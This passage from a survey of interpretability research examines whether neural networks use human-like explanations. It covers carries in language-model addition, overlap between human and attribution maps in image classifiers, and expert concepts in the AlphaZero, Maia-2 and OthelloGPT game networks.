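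The main experiments used only sums without carries, so they could not test the step that connects the columns. Suppose the ones group in 347 + 231 is replaced with the ones group from a sum whose ones digits add up to 15. The schoolbook method would then give 585, because the new carry raises the tens digit from 7 to 8, whereas independent groups would give 575. According to Dalton, swaps of these neurons failed to adjust the carries correctly. So the model seems to work by columns to some extent, but the swaps didn't reproduce how one column affects the next.

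#### A carry that is rounded down

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, keep the carry but change what kind of variable it is. They gave Alibaba's Qwen3-4B 10,000 problems in which it had to add three ten-digit numbers. Language models write the answer from left to right, so they need to know the carry into a column before they have written any of the digits that produce it. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential Φ, and rounds it down:

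Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the ones to 11. The carry potential for the hundreds is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which rounds down to a carry of 1.

This gives exactly the same answers as the schoolbook method unless the estimate is noisy. In 34 + 25, the carry potential for the tens is 0.9, and in 32 + 21 it is 0.3. Both sums have a carry of 0, so we would not expect a network that stores only a 0 or a 1 to make more errors on one than the other. But if the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 (an invented figure), the estimate for 34 + 25 would reach 1 about 16 percent of the time, and the network would answer 69. For 32 + 21, this would almost never happen.

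Wen and colleagues found the matching pattern, with more errors where Φ was close to a whole number. They also found that, in the model's final layer, activations for the next higher carry were closer to those for problems with a Φ of about 0.9 than to those for problems with a Φ of about 0.1. This explains why many wrong answers are off by one in a single digit.

The arrangement of the activations does not show that the network uses Φ, and by the final layer the network has almost finished choosing the digit. A researcher could test whether it uses Φ by pushing the activation slightly in the direction of higher Φ. If it does, the same small push should change the answer for 34 + 25 but not for 32 + 21. If the network stores the carry as 0 or 1, both sums should need about the same push.

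### Why a readable carry is not enough

Probes can detect carries in at least some models. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) trained probes on three-digit additions, and by layer 19 they detected carries from every column with almost perfect accuracy. In a similar experiment, probes could identify the sum almost perfectly from layer 19 onwards. If the model uses the carry to work out the sum, the carry should be available first, but these experiments do not clearly show that it was.

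A probe may be able to read the carry from a model's activations even if the model doesn't add by the schoolbook method. If the activations contain the ones digits of both numbers (a₀ and b₀) and of the answer (s₀), the probe can calculate the carry as (a₀ + b₀ − s₀) / 10. For 36 + 59, this is (6 + 9 − 5) / 10 = 1. The formula is a weighted sum, so a linear probe could learn it. Limiting probes to linear maps therefore doesn't prevent this false discovery, though it guards against some others.

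Mueller and colleagues therefore used swaps to look for a carry in Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 2B as the models added two-digit numbers. They tried five methods of choosing what to copy. Half of the pairs of sums were random, and half were designed so that swapping the carry always changed the answer. In Llama, distributed alignment search was the most accurate method, averaging 54 percent across layers and reaching 65 percent in the best layer. In Gemma, no method exceeded 44 percent in any layer, a result the researchers describe as no better than chance.

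The 65 percent is not clear evidence of partial success, because the designed pairs had a flaw. In the pair 17 + 75 = 92 and 11 + 71 = 82, for example, copying the second sum's carry into the first should change the answer to 82, but so should copying the tens digit or the whole answer. When Mueller and colleagues looked at the two kinds of pairs separately, swaps in Llama's middle layers succeeded on the designed pairs but failed completely on the random ones. They concluded that the method had probably found the tens digit of the answer.

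The combined score can be misleading. By a rough calculation, a swap that does nothing scores about 25 percent, because it gets every designed pair wrong but gets about half of the random pairs right, since half of them have the same carry. A swap of the tens digit scores about 55 percent, because it gets every designed pair right and perhaps one in ten random pairs right by luck. That score would make the tens digit look like a moderately good carry, even though the swap contained no carry.

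### Swapping carries in Olmo-3

Dalton made a more demanding attempt with Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which published versions from successive stages of its training. Dalton mostly compared an early version, trained on example answers, with the final one, which was also trained on comparisons between answers and on problems with checkable solutions.

The test problems had two, four or six digits. The longer ones matter because a model may have memorized short sums. In the public data from these training stages, Dalton found 76 of 98 two-digit test sums, but only one four-digit sum (9999 + 1) and no six-digit sums. The swaps used four-digit sums, unlike those of Mueller and colleagues.

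Probes read the carry much less accurately than in *Addition in Four Movements*. At the end of the question, they identified the carry into a column correctly 71.1 percent of the time in the early version and 73.8 percent in the final one. Always naming the more common value would have been right 57.3 percent of the time. Two thirds of the way through the model's written reasoning, the probes were barely better than this baseline. They had only 192 problems to learn from for the early version and 125 for the final one, so better probes might find more.

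Dalton then tried to change the carry in three ways. The first was to move an activation along the probe's direction until it resembled one from a problem with the opposite carry. This made the predicted answer no more likely than moving the activation equally far in random directions did.

The second was distributed alignment search, which Dalton trained on 1,024 pairs of sums with opposite carries into one column. Dalton chose the pairs so that swapping this carry should change only one digit of the answer and leave the next carry unchanged. The search selected directions in layer 7 that took up about half of the activation, and Dalton tested them on 64 new pairs.

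| Result on the 64 new pairs | Early version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Complete answer as predicted | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Digit in the chosen column changed | 1.6% | 14.1% |
| All other digits unchanged | 62.5% | 90.3% |

In the final version, 8 of the 64 answers were exactly as predicted. The most common failure was that the digit did not change. In the early version, the swap worked once but damaged other digits in more than a third of the pairs. A less strict test that counted any change in the answer would have made this damage look like an effect on addition.

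The third method copied whole activations for the eight tokens just before the model worked on the chosen column. At layer 27 of 32, this never produced the complete predicted answer, though it rarely changed the other digits.

### Carries written in the chain of thought

The models in these experiments can also write down their carries. Olmo-3 may write in its reasoning that the tens add up to 12, "so the output is 2 with a carry of 1", and then add 2 + 4 + 1 for the hundreds. A written carry becomes part of the model's input for the next step, so it could affect the calculation even if the network has no separate internal carry.

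A written carry is a step in the calculation itself, unlike a planted hint. Dalton tested whether Olmo-3 used the carry in 51 four-digit problems by blocking the model from drawing on selected parts of its own text as it continued writing. Blocking only the place where the model added the carry had little more effect than blocking a random part of similar length. Also blocking the earlier statement of the carry changed the relevant digit significantly more often than blocking two random parts, at least in the final version. The model could probably recover the carry from either statement when the other was blocked.

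Blocking both statements also disturbed other digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing its answer. Some of the effect may therefore come from losing a coherent piece of reasoning, regardless of the carry it contained. A more specific test would change "carry 1" to "carry 0" in the text and nothing else. If the model uses the written value, the next column's sum should be one lower.

Written reasoning in general clearly influences the answer. On ten problems, both versions were right when they answered directly, but the early version reached a wrong answer when it wrote out its reasoning. When Dalton gave both versions this wrong reasoning to continue from, the early version repeated the wrong answer all ten times and the final version seven times. Dalton also interrupted the reasoning at various points and asked for the answer. The models could often answer correctly before they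 had written anything, did much worse after the first few steps, and recovered towards the end.

Claude 3.5 Haiku had already answered 95 when it described carrying the 1, so the description could not have contributed to the answer. If the model had written the same steps first, they might have helped produce the answer. A schoolbook explanation can therefore be false of a model's direct answers but at least partly true of its written calculations.

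### Why the swaps may have failed

#### A different algorithm

The simplest explanation is that these models do not store a carry as a separate 0 or 1. The tracing of Claude 3.5 Haiku and the helix account both describe ways of adding without one. The methods Mueller and colleagues used can also find variables when they exist. In multiple-choice questions, distributed alignment search located the position of the correct option with 91 to 100 percent accuracy in each model's best layer, much better than it did for the carry.

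Some of Olmo-3's errors also suggest that it does not pass a carry from column to column. All versions did best on sums in which a carry passed through every column (at least 96.8 percent correct), although a long chain of carries should give a model that works column by column many chances to go wrong. They did worst on sums whose digits suggested carries but did not produce a long chain (65.6 to 73.8 percent). This would fit a noisy estimate like the one Wen and colleagues describe, but special patterns such as 9999 + 1 may be easy for other reasons.

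The schoolbook method also works from right to left, so writing the answer in that order might be expected to suit a model that uses it. When the models had to do this, accuracy fell from 85.9 to 56.9 percent in the final version and from 81.6 to 22.7 percent in the early one. This is only weak evidence that the models don't use the method, because the format is unfamiliar and Dalton used different sums for the two conditions.

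#### A distributed code

The carry could also exist in a form that the swaps did not capture. The network may hold it in several layers or positions at once, or recompute it from the digits in the question after a researcher changes it in one place. Dalton's experiment on written carries makes this more plausible, because the model coped with losing one statement of the carry but not both. The network might also store the carry in a nonlinear form that no set of directions can isolate. Mueller and colleagues mention this possibility, as does Dalton.

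An explanation of this kind is hard to disprove because a researcher can always propose a more complicated code. Sutter and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible search will find a carry in almost any network. A researcher who proposes a distributed carry would therefore need to make a prediction specific to it, for example that changing two particular places together works when changing either one alone does not.

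#### A weak method

Dalton warns that the negative results may depend on the chosen locations and settings. The search used 1,024 training pairs, while Mueller and colleagues used about 30,000 examples for their addition task. It also failed on the pairs used to choose between versions of the search, reaching only 9.4 percent accuracy for the final model. This could mean there was nothing to find, or that the search had not learned enough to find it.

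The three explanations are compatible, and none applies equally to every model. Researchers found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a method other than the schoolbook one, at least for the sums they traced. In Llama 3.1 8B, the apparent carry was probably the tens digit. Olmo-3 may still have an internal carry, because no experiment has identified another method that it uses.

### From a verbal report to a test

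The work on addition suggests a procedure for testing other human explanations on a network:

1. **Choose a report with definite steps.** "I carried the one" is suitable, while "I just saw it" is not. Researchers can only claim that a network works like people if they have also checked that the report is true of the people.

2. **Write the report as a causal model, along with its rivals.** The rivals should give the same correct answers by different means. For addition, they include recalling the sum, combining an estimate with a last digit, and rounding a continuous carry. Testing the schoolbook method alone invites researchers to accept it because it is simple and familiar, which is a reason why people like an explanation rather than evidence for it.

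3. **Find problems on which the models disagree.** The network should solve the problems reliably but be unlikely to have memorised them. Researchers can then compare patterns of errors, as with 34 + 25 and 32 + 21, and work out what each causal model predicts for a swap. If two models predict the same answer for a pair, that pair cannot help to choose between them.

4. **Use probes to decide where to look.** A probe for the carry needs a baseline that always names the more common value, and another that calculates the carry from the digits and the answer. It also helps to check the order. If the carry becomes readable only together with the answer, it may be a by-product.

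5. **Swap the variable and require the exact predicted result.** The chosen digit should change by the right amount, and the other digits should change only where the causal model says so. Researchers should fix the location and settings on one set of problems and report the accuracy on another, separately for each kind of pair.

6. **Include swaps that should do nothing.** Copying the carry from 27 + 15 into 36 + 59 should leave the answer at 95, since both sums carry. Changes of the same size in random directions should not produce the predicted answer either. Researchers can also run the whole search for a variable that no sensible method of adding needs, such as whether the ones digits add up to a multiple of 3. If swaps of this variable work as well as swaps of the carry, the search is too flexible.

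7. **Include a swap that should work.** Before treating a failed swap as evidence against the carry, researchers should use the same method, with as much training data, on something the network is known to represent, such as the last digit of the answer. If that fails too, the problem is probably the method. If it succeeds and the carry still fails, the next step is to run the swaps for which the rival models predict a different answer.

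## Evidence people mark and evidence models use

A researcher could ask people to highlight the parts of the problem they used to add 36 and 59, instead of asking how they added them. Anyone who worked out the answer would highlight all four digits, whether they carried the 1 or combined an estimate with a last digit. An accurate map of what a network uses would also cover all four digits for either method. Such marks therefore reveal less than a description of steps. However, people can mark evidence even when they have no steps to describe, such as when they recognise a dog in a photograph.

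*On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2022) separates three kinds of explanation that researchers often treat as one. Evidence is the part of the input that supports a label. A proximal mechanism describes how the evidence leads to the label, and a procedure is a rule that someone else could follow. In one example, the task is to decide whether the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The evidence is a sentence introducing the album and another giving July 1, 1997 as the date "it" appeared. The mechanism is that "it" refers to the album and the date refers to its release. A procedure for a different task, finding married couples in news articles, is to check whether "and his wife" appears between two names.

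The evidence a person marks for a label does not show how they chose it. Someone could highlight the same words, "and his wife", whether they inferred from them that the couple was married or already knew this and then looked for words to support the label.

The words people mark also depend on the question they are asked. Tan compares two datasets of highlighted reviews. In one, people were asked to mark the most important words that would tell someone to see the film, and in the other, all words that reflect the sentiment. In "a brilliant script, superb acting and a moving ending", one phrase might be enough for the first question, while the second requires all three. A model that relied only on "superb" could agree well with one set of highlights and poorly with the other.

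### Computing a map and an overlap score

The studies below all use images. People can draw around the regions they consider important, click on them, or sharpen parts of a blurred picture. The accuracy of these marks depends on people knowing which regions they used, and people sometimes confabulate. Eye tracking avoids this problem, but people tend to look at the centre of a picture and at eye-catching details, even when these are irrelevant to the task.

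For the network, researchers compute an attribution map, which gives each pixel a number for its influence on the output. The simplest method uses gradients. Suppose a network gives a photograph a score of 8.00 for "dog", and brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises the score to 8.03. The gradient for this pixel is 0.03 / 0.01 = 3. If the same change to a background pixel has no effect, that pixel's gradient is 0. Gradients measure the effect of tiny changes, so they can miss a region the network depends on. Brightening the dog's eye slightly may not change the score, even if covering the eye would change the answer.

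Grad-CAM, another common method, starts from a late layer, where groups of activations respond to patterns at different places in the image. It weights each group by its contribution to the score, adds the groups together and enlarges the result to the size of the image. This produces smoother but coarser maps.

Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, in *Explanation Alignment*, compare such maps with human regions in two ways. One is intersection over union, the area that both regions share divided by the area that at least one of them covers:

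IoU = |H ∩ S| / |H ∪ S|

Here H is the human region and S is the region where the attribution map exceeds some threshold. Suppose an image is divided into 16 squares, and a person marks the four that contain a dog's head. The map's four strongest squares are two of these and two that show the dog's lead. The regions share two squares and together cover six, so the score is 2 / 6, or about 0.33. Four squares chosen at random would score about 0.16 on average.

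The other score, the Pointing Game, measures only whether the map's strongest point lies inside the human region. In the example, the result depends on whether the strongest square shows the head or the lead.

### Where people and networks look to answer questions

Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, showed people a blurred picture with a question about it, such as "How many players are visible in the image?" People sharpened the parts they needed by rubbing them with the mouse. In an early version, they had to find the answer themselves and sometimes stopped too soon. Someone who had found two players could miss a third, which would leave the map of sharpened areas incomplete. The researchers therefore gave people the answer and asked them to sharpen only what someone else would need to answer the question.

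To test these maps, a second group answered the questions using the partly sharpened pictures. They got 78.7 percent right, compared with 80 percent for people who saw the original pictures, so the marked regions contained nearly everything people needed.

The networks in this study had attention weights, numbers that determine how much each region of the picture contributes to the next step. The researchers ranked the regions by these weights and by the human maps, then correlated the two rankings. The best network had a correlation of 0.26 with the human maps, while different people's maps had a correlation of 0.62 with each other. A program that predicted where people look when they have no question to answer had a correlation of 0.50 with the human maps.

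Much of that program's success came from favouring the centre of the picture. A map that highlighted only the centre had a correlation of 0.46 with the human maps, higher than any of the networks. When the researchers kept only human maps that did not favour the centre, the program's correlation fell to −0.06 and the best network's to 0.11. The network's map therefore contained only a little information about what people needed to answer the question.

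A centre bias can still inflate scores. *Human versus Computer Vision* (2026) found that distance from the centre was the main influence on four networks trained to predict human attention.

#### A high score from an almost uniform map

Rank correlation also ignores how concentrated an attention map is. If a person's attention to four regions is 70, 20, 7 and 3 percent, and a network's is 25.3, 25.1, 24.9 and 24.7 percent, the rankings are identical and the correlation is 1, even though the network's attention is spread almost evenly.

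*Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) compared the attention maps of four image-captioning networks with the eye movements of 49 people. Some participants described the whole scene, and others said what a person in it was paying attention to. Two of the networks wrote their captions with a transformer and two with an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a sequence one item at a time. The LSTM networks' maps agreed with people 81 to 89 percent as well as people agreed with each other. The transformers' maps reached only 47 to 74 percent, even though the researchers used the part of each transformer's attention that matched people best.

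However, the LSTM networks spread their attention almost evenly over about 195 of the 196 regions, while people's attention was equivalent to looking at 18 to 26. The networks' maps also changed less between the two tasks than people's did. Christian and colleagues suggest that diffuse maps may score well partly because they cover places people glance at while exploring a picture. The standard for matching people was also fairly low, since two people's maps correlated at only about 0.25 to 0.27.

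### Agreement fell as image networks became more accurate

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) uses human maps from two online games. In both, a player reveals parts of a picture to a partner, who tries to recognise the object. The partner is another person in Clicktionary, which covers 200 images, and a neural network in ClickMe, which covers 196,499. ClickMe players may therefore have learned to reveal what helps a network, which would make their maps a less accurate record of what people use.

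The researchers computed gradient maps for 84 networks trained to recognise objects. They divided each network's correlation with the ClickMe maps by 0.66, the correlation between maps from two halves of the players. DenseNet121 agreed most with people, at 38 percent of the human level. Agreement declined among more accurate networks. ConvNext, the most accurate at 85.8 percent, reached only 22 percent, about the same as a network with 63 percent accuracy. People tended to choose the faces of animals and the useful parts of objects, such as the blade of a shovel, while the networks relied more on the surroundings.

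Only 42 of the 84 networks agreed with people better than a baseline that used the average human map for every image. The method may also have affected the comparison between types of network. Bang and colleagues found that gradient maps of transformers often consist of rectangular patches, and they warn against comparing transformers' scores directly with those of convolutional networks, an older design for images. This problem cannot explain ConvNext's low score, because ConvNext is convolutional.

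In another experiment, which did not use gradients, Fel and colleagues hid most of each picture and revealed between 1 and 100 percent of the pixels that were important according to Clicktionary. People had 550 milliseconds to decide whether the picture showed an animal, and the networks classified the same pictures. The researchers compared how quickly people's and networks' accuracy rose as more of the important pixels became visible. More accurate networks again tended to resemble people less, which makes it unlikely that the decline in resemblance is only a flaw in the attribution method.

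Fel and colleagues suggest that the networks may have improved partly by using shortcuts, such as backgrounds that often appear with an object. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) restates the trade-off between accuracy and agreement. But when Bang and colleagues measured how well 195 networks agreed with boxes drawn around the objects, they found that accurate networks could have low agreement and inaccurate networks could have high agreement. Whether agreement falls with accuracy may therefore depend on which networks and human-marked regions researchers compare.

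### Training networks to match human maps

Fel and colleagues also trained networks to recognise objects and match the ClickMe maps at the same time. The training penalised differences between a network's gradient map and the human map, both in fine detail and in blurred versions. For a vision transformer, which processes an image in patches, agreement with the human maps rose from 28.7 to 72.6 percent and accuracy rose by 4 percent.

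The higher agreement was expected, because the training directly rewarded it. The experiment with partly hidden pictures is better evidence, because the network's accuracy rose with the revealed pixels in a more human-like way, even though the training did not require it to use them as people did. The human maps therefore seem to have changed how the network recognised objects, as well as how its gradient map looked.

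In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, Knights (2026) trained a vision transformer on maps of where people looked in everyday photographs, changing only its attention weights. Such training might teach a network that people look near the centre, so Knights also trained a control network on the same maps, but assigned them to the wrong pictures. The properly trained network agreed with people better than both the control and the original network did, and it recognised objects as accurately as before. It also gained a slight preference for small objects, which people share, although its attention remained much more spread out than theirs.

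With accuracy unchanged, the network may have learned to recognise objects from the regions people look at, or its attention map may have changed without much effect on how it reaches its answers. In the second case, the training would have made the map more plausible but not more faithful. Covering the regions that gained attention would help distinguish the two cases, since a network that now relies on those regions should be affected more than the original.

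The procedure also does not work for every network. When Knights applied an equivalent one to a convolutional network, the network's agreement with people fell sharply and its accuracy dropped from 80.3 to 68.7 percent.

### Finding a planted shortcut

Bang and colleagues tested whether overlap scores reveal a shortcut that they had deliberately put in the training data. They added a coloured square to the corner of pictures of handwritten digits. One network was trained on pictures where each digit had its own colour, such as red for 0 and orange for 1, while the other was trained on pictures with random colours.

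| | Trained with random colours | Trained with matching colours |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when colours match the digits | 98.1% | 99.6% |
| Accuracy when colours are random | 98.1% | 46.1% |
| Strongest point of the map on the digit | 69.9% | 4.8% |
| Strongest point of the map on the square | 0% | 93.7% |

The drop in accuracy with random colours shows that the second network relied on the square. The attribution map correctly showed this reliance, and researchers who did not know about the square could have noticed a problem from the map's low overlap with the digit.

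The results for a more realistic shortcut, hair colour, were harder to interpret. The researchers trained a network to recognise smiles in photographs where people with black hair smiled far more often than people with blond hair. The map's strongest point was never on the mouth. But for a network trained on balanced photographs, the strongest point was on the mouth only 26.3 percent of the time, even though this network was 92.4 percent accurate on a balanced test. People can also recognise a smile from the eyes and cheeks, so a region that contains only the mouth is incomplete.

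The researchers took the "human explanation" in these experiments from existing information, such as the pixels of the digit or the position of the mouth, not from reports by people who had judged the pictures. A box around a dog likewise shows where the dog is, though people may recognise the dog mainly by its face.

Networks trained the same way can rely on different evidence. Bang and colleagues trained three copies of the smile network on the balanced photographs, and all were 92 or 93 percent accurate. The strongest point was on the mouth in 84 percent of pictures for one copy and on the nose in 54 percent for another, while the third was divided between mouth and nose. People's marks may therefore fit one network but not another trained on the same task.

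### What a low overlap means

A low score may mean that the network uses a shortcut, that the attribution map fails to show what the network uses, or that the human mark leaves something out. Müller, Thoß and colleagues point out in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* that comparing maps cannot distinguish between these explanations, so they had people and a network classify pictures from the marked regions alone.

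The network had learned to sort photographs into 365 kinds of places. The researchers chose 60 photographs and hid all but 5 percent of each. They selected the visible part using people's eye movements, people's drawings, Grad-CAM, or XRAI, an attribution method that highlights connected regions. In the stricter of two experiments, 24 new participants saw a label, such as "lighthouse", and decided whether the visible part matched it. The table shows the results for photographs of lighthouses and windmills.

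| How the visible part was chosen | People correct | Right answer among the network's top five |
|---|---|---|
| Eye movements | 96.0% | 35% |
| Drawings | 95.8% | 80% |
| Grad-CAM | 85.0% | 30% |
| XRAI | 92.5% | 50% |

People and the network had different tasks, so figures can be compared only within a column. The network's figures are also rough because each is based on only 20 photographs. Still, the network did much better with the regions people drew than with those from either attribution method, even though those methods were supposed to explain this network. Grad-CAM often showed the lower part of a lighthouse and hid the more distinctive top. If its maps overlapped little with people's drawings, Grad-CAM would be at least partly the cause.

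People can also misjudge which evidence is useful. Müller and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Zhang and colleagues in which people ranked pieces of complex scenes by importance. They put the main object first and neglected its surroundings. Other people then needed fewer pieces to recognise a scene when an attribution method had chosen the order than when people had.

Showing both regions to both people and the network, then covering each region in the full picture, can separate the three explanations:

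| Reason for the low overlap | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The network uses a shortcut | Changing the shortcut changes the network's answer, while covering the human mark has little effect |
| The attribution map is poor | The network answers better from the human mark than from the map's region, and covering the map's region has little effect |
| The human mark is incomplete | People cannot answer from the mark alone, but can when they also see what it left out |

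A network may be able to use a region that it normally ignores, so researchers should cover the region to test whether the network relies on it. A network that can recognise a lighthouse from its top alone might still rely on the sea when given the whole photograph. Researchers should also cover random regions of the same size, since hiding any part of a picture may disturb the network.

In Müller and colleagues' experiment, the drawings and eye movements selected similar content, and people did equally well with both, but the network did much worse with the eye movements. The researchers suspect that the scattered blobs left by the eye movements lowered its accuracy. For indoor scenes, the network never had the right answer among its top five, whichever method had chosen the visible 5 percent, so the test could not distinguish a good map from a bad one.

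Changing the content of a region avoids some of these problems. Bang and colleagues did this by giving the coloured squares random colours, which kept the pictures similar to those in the training data. A researcher who suspects that a network uses the sea to recognise lighthouses could likewise replace the sea with fields and leave the lighthouse untouched.

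## Chess and Othello: players' concepts inside game networks

Chess players can name much of what they recognise, such as forks, pins and passed pawns, whereas a mark on a picture shows only where someone looked. Programmers have written exact rules for detecting many of these chess concepts in any position. In chess and similar games, researchers can therefore test whether a network uses the concepts that experts name.

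### What chess masters said while choosing a move

In *Thought and Choice in Chess*, de Groot (1978) analysed think-aloud protocols of players choosing a move, to learn why masters find good moves that weaker players overlook. The participants in his 1938 experiment included the world champions Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe.

In the protocols, masters considered about as many moves as weaker players and looked about as far ahead, but they found the good moves much sooner. According to de Groot, Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. De Groot concluded that masters rely mainly on perception, trained by years of practice to pick out what matters.

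Critics replied that de Groot's experiment may have been too small to detect a difference in search depth. Later data from players below master level showed a small difference of about half a move by one side for every 200 rating points. In *Expertise in complex decision making*, Connors, Burns and Campitelli repeated the study 70 years later with 22 players. The grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the others, but the results supported de Groot's overall conclusions.

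The protocols give interpretability researchers good evidence of which moves a player examined, since players had those moves in mind as they spoke. They give much less evidence of why a good move occurred to a master. A causal model based only on the protocols would describe how players search, which is largely the same for masters and amateurs, and leave out most of what makes masters better. Concepts may help fill this gap, because a player who can't explain how they noticed a threat can still name it.

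### Scoring human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search procedure uses these outputs to examine lines of play. Its training included no human games, so any human concepts in its network cannot have come from imitating people.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for such concepts in AlphaZero's network alone, without its search. They defined a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a position. For example, "bishop pair" is 1 if the player to move has a bishop on each colour of square and 0 otherwise, and "mobility" measures how freely the pieces can move. They took many of their concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose designers had written such rules by hand, and wrote another 116 themselves.

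They then trained linear probes to predict each concept from the 16,384 numbers in a layer's activation, using positions from human games. A penalty on large weights made each probe rely on only a small part of the activation. For concepts with a range of values, the score was

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c is the true value for a position, ĉ the probe's prediction and c̄ the average. Suppose three positions have mobility scores of 1, 2 and 3, and the probe predicts 1.5, 2 and 2.5. The squared errors add up to 0.5 and the squared distances from the average to 2, so r² is 0.75. A probe that always predicted the average would score 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers used equal numbers of positive and negative examples and rescaled accuracy so that guessing scored 0.

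McGrath and colleagues repeated this for every layer and for many versions of the network saved during a million training steps. Their plots show where in the network a concept becomes readable, and when in training. Stockfish's overall score for a position was barely readable early on. Its readability began to improve substantially after 16,000 steps and levelled off at about 128,000, with an r² above 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards. Many other concepts started to become more readable at around 32,000 steps, when AlphaZero's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly. A second training run gave very similar results.

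Some concepts did not fit this pattern. Stockfish's scores for threats and material imbalance were most readable in an early layer and much less so later. The network may use them for intermediate calculations and then discard them, or it may store them in a nonlinear form. A few concepts were hardly readable in any layer, and many of these concerned pawns. AlphaZero may not represent them, or the penalty may have prevented the probes from combining information about so many pieces.

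#### Why a readable concept may not be used

The board determines all of these concepts, and the network receives the board as input, so a probe can only show how easy they are to extract. McGrath and colleagues also trained probes on the raw input. Many concepts were easier to extract from the activations than from the input, which means the network had already partly computed them.

But the probe may have found something that only correlates with the concept. Testing this by changing the position is difficult because chess concepts depend on each other. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the network uses the fact that a queen can be captured. If the queen is shielding its king, moving the queen to safety exposes the king to check, so a change in the network's evaluation could be due to the check. Changing the network's activations instead avoids this problem but may put the network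 into a state that never occurs in normal play.

Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, found that many concepts readable from the chess network Maia-2 seem to have little influence on its move. Maia-2 predicts the moves of human players and takes a player's rating as an input, so it can play like a beginner or a strong amateur. The researchers collected more than a million positions in which it blundered at the lowest rating and found the best move at higher ones. Linear probes for 172 concepts were about 96 percent accurate on average, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating.

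This stability is partly expected, because the board, and so the correct answer for every probe, was the same at all ratings. The network might also pass on information about the board whether or not that information affects its moves. The researchers therefore also amplified features related to the relevant concepts. This raised the share of best moves at ratings below 1200 from 14.4 to 42.7 percent, compared with 16.3 percent when they amplified random features. Retraining only the final layer, which converts activations into moves, raised the share to 82.8 percent.

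The retrained layer learned from the best moves, so its success shows what someone could extract from the activations rather than what Maia-2 normally does with them, a distinction Jiao and colleagues also make. Still, the amplification results suggest that these features can improve the move and that the original network gives them too little weight at low ratings. Maia-2 can therefore make a beginner's mistake even when its activations represent the threat that a beginner may have missed.

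### One square on an Othello board

The chess concepts in these studies had exact definitions, but some of them involved judgement. McGrath and colleagues used Stockfish 8 as the standard and call that choice arbitrary, because other chess programs and individual grandmasters would assess positions differently. In Othello, researchers chose a definition that required no judgement, but it turned out not to suit the network.

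Othello is played with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. When a player places a disc that encloses a line of the opponent's discs, those discs are flipped to the player's colour. A move is legal only if it flips at least one disc. OthelloGPT is a small language model trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only input is the list of moves, such as "D3, C5", and it predicts which moves could come next. Its training data did not include the rules or a description of the board.

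*Emergent World Representations* (2022), the study that introduced the network, nevertheless found the board in its activations, using probes that classified each square as black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes worked well and linear ones did not, so the network seemed to store the board in a complicated form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed only the labels, from "black" and "white" to "mine" (the discs of the player about to move) and "yours" (the opponent's). The table shows each probe's accuracy in its best layer.

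| Probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No probe, always naming the most common state of the square at that point in the game | 61.8% |
| Linear: black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear: black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

Even the 75 percent may reflect little information about colour. Averaged over a full game, slightly less than half of the squares are empty, so a probe that identified every empty square but picked disc colours at random would be right about 73 percent of the time. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) recommends comparing every probe with a floor of this kind, the score that simple information from the input would give.

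#### Why the labels mattered

Suppose Black opens with D3, which flips the white disc on D4 to black, and White replies with C5. The disc stays black after White's reply, but it changes from "yours" on White's turn to "mine" on Black's turn.

Let m be 1 if the disc on D4 is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours". Let p be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. There are four cases:

| About to move | Disc on D4 | p | m |
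|---|---|---|---|
| Black | black | 1 | 1 |
| Black | white | 1 | −1 |
| White | black | −1 | −1 |
| White | white | −1 | 1 |

The disc is black exactly when m × p is 1. If the network stores only m and p, a linear probe for colour needs a weighted sum, w₁m + w₂p + b, that is positive for black and negative for white. The sums for the two black cases, w₁ + w₂ + b and −w₁ − w₂ + b, add up to 2b, so b must be positive. The sums for the two white cases also add up to 2b, so b must be negative. No choice of weights can satisfy both conditions. A nonlinear probe can multiply m by p, which explains why it succeeded.

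A researcher who had tested only positions with Black to move would have found colour easy to read, because "black" and "mine" mean the same thing in those positions. This problem did not arise with AlphaZero because its designers had already arranged the input from the point of view of the player to move.

Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. Here the preconception was that the network would label discs by colour, as a spectator would. Whether a move is legal depends on whose discs are whose, and a player would naturally say "my disc". *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) gives the same reason for calling "mine" the more natural label.

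#### Changing the disc

To test whether OthelloGPT uses this representation, Nanda and colleagues added the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations and checked which moves the network predicted as legal. After Black's D3, White can play C3, C5 or E3. If the disc on D4 were white, C3 would no longer be legal, and D2, D6 and F4 would become legal. An intervention that makes D4 "mine" for White should change the network's predictions to match.

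Across 1,000 test positions, the intervention reduced the average number of errors in the network's predictions from 2.72 to 0.10, measured against the legal moves on the changed board. The earlier method, which used nonlinear probes and a more complicated procedure, left 0.12 errors. Both studies therefore found that the network uses its representation of the board, and the new labels gave a simpler account of how the network stores it.

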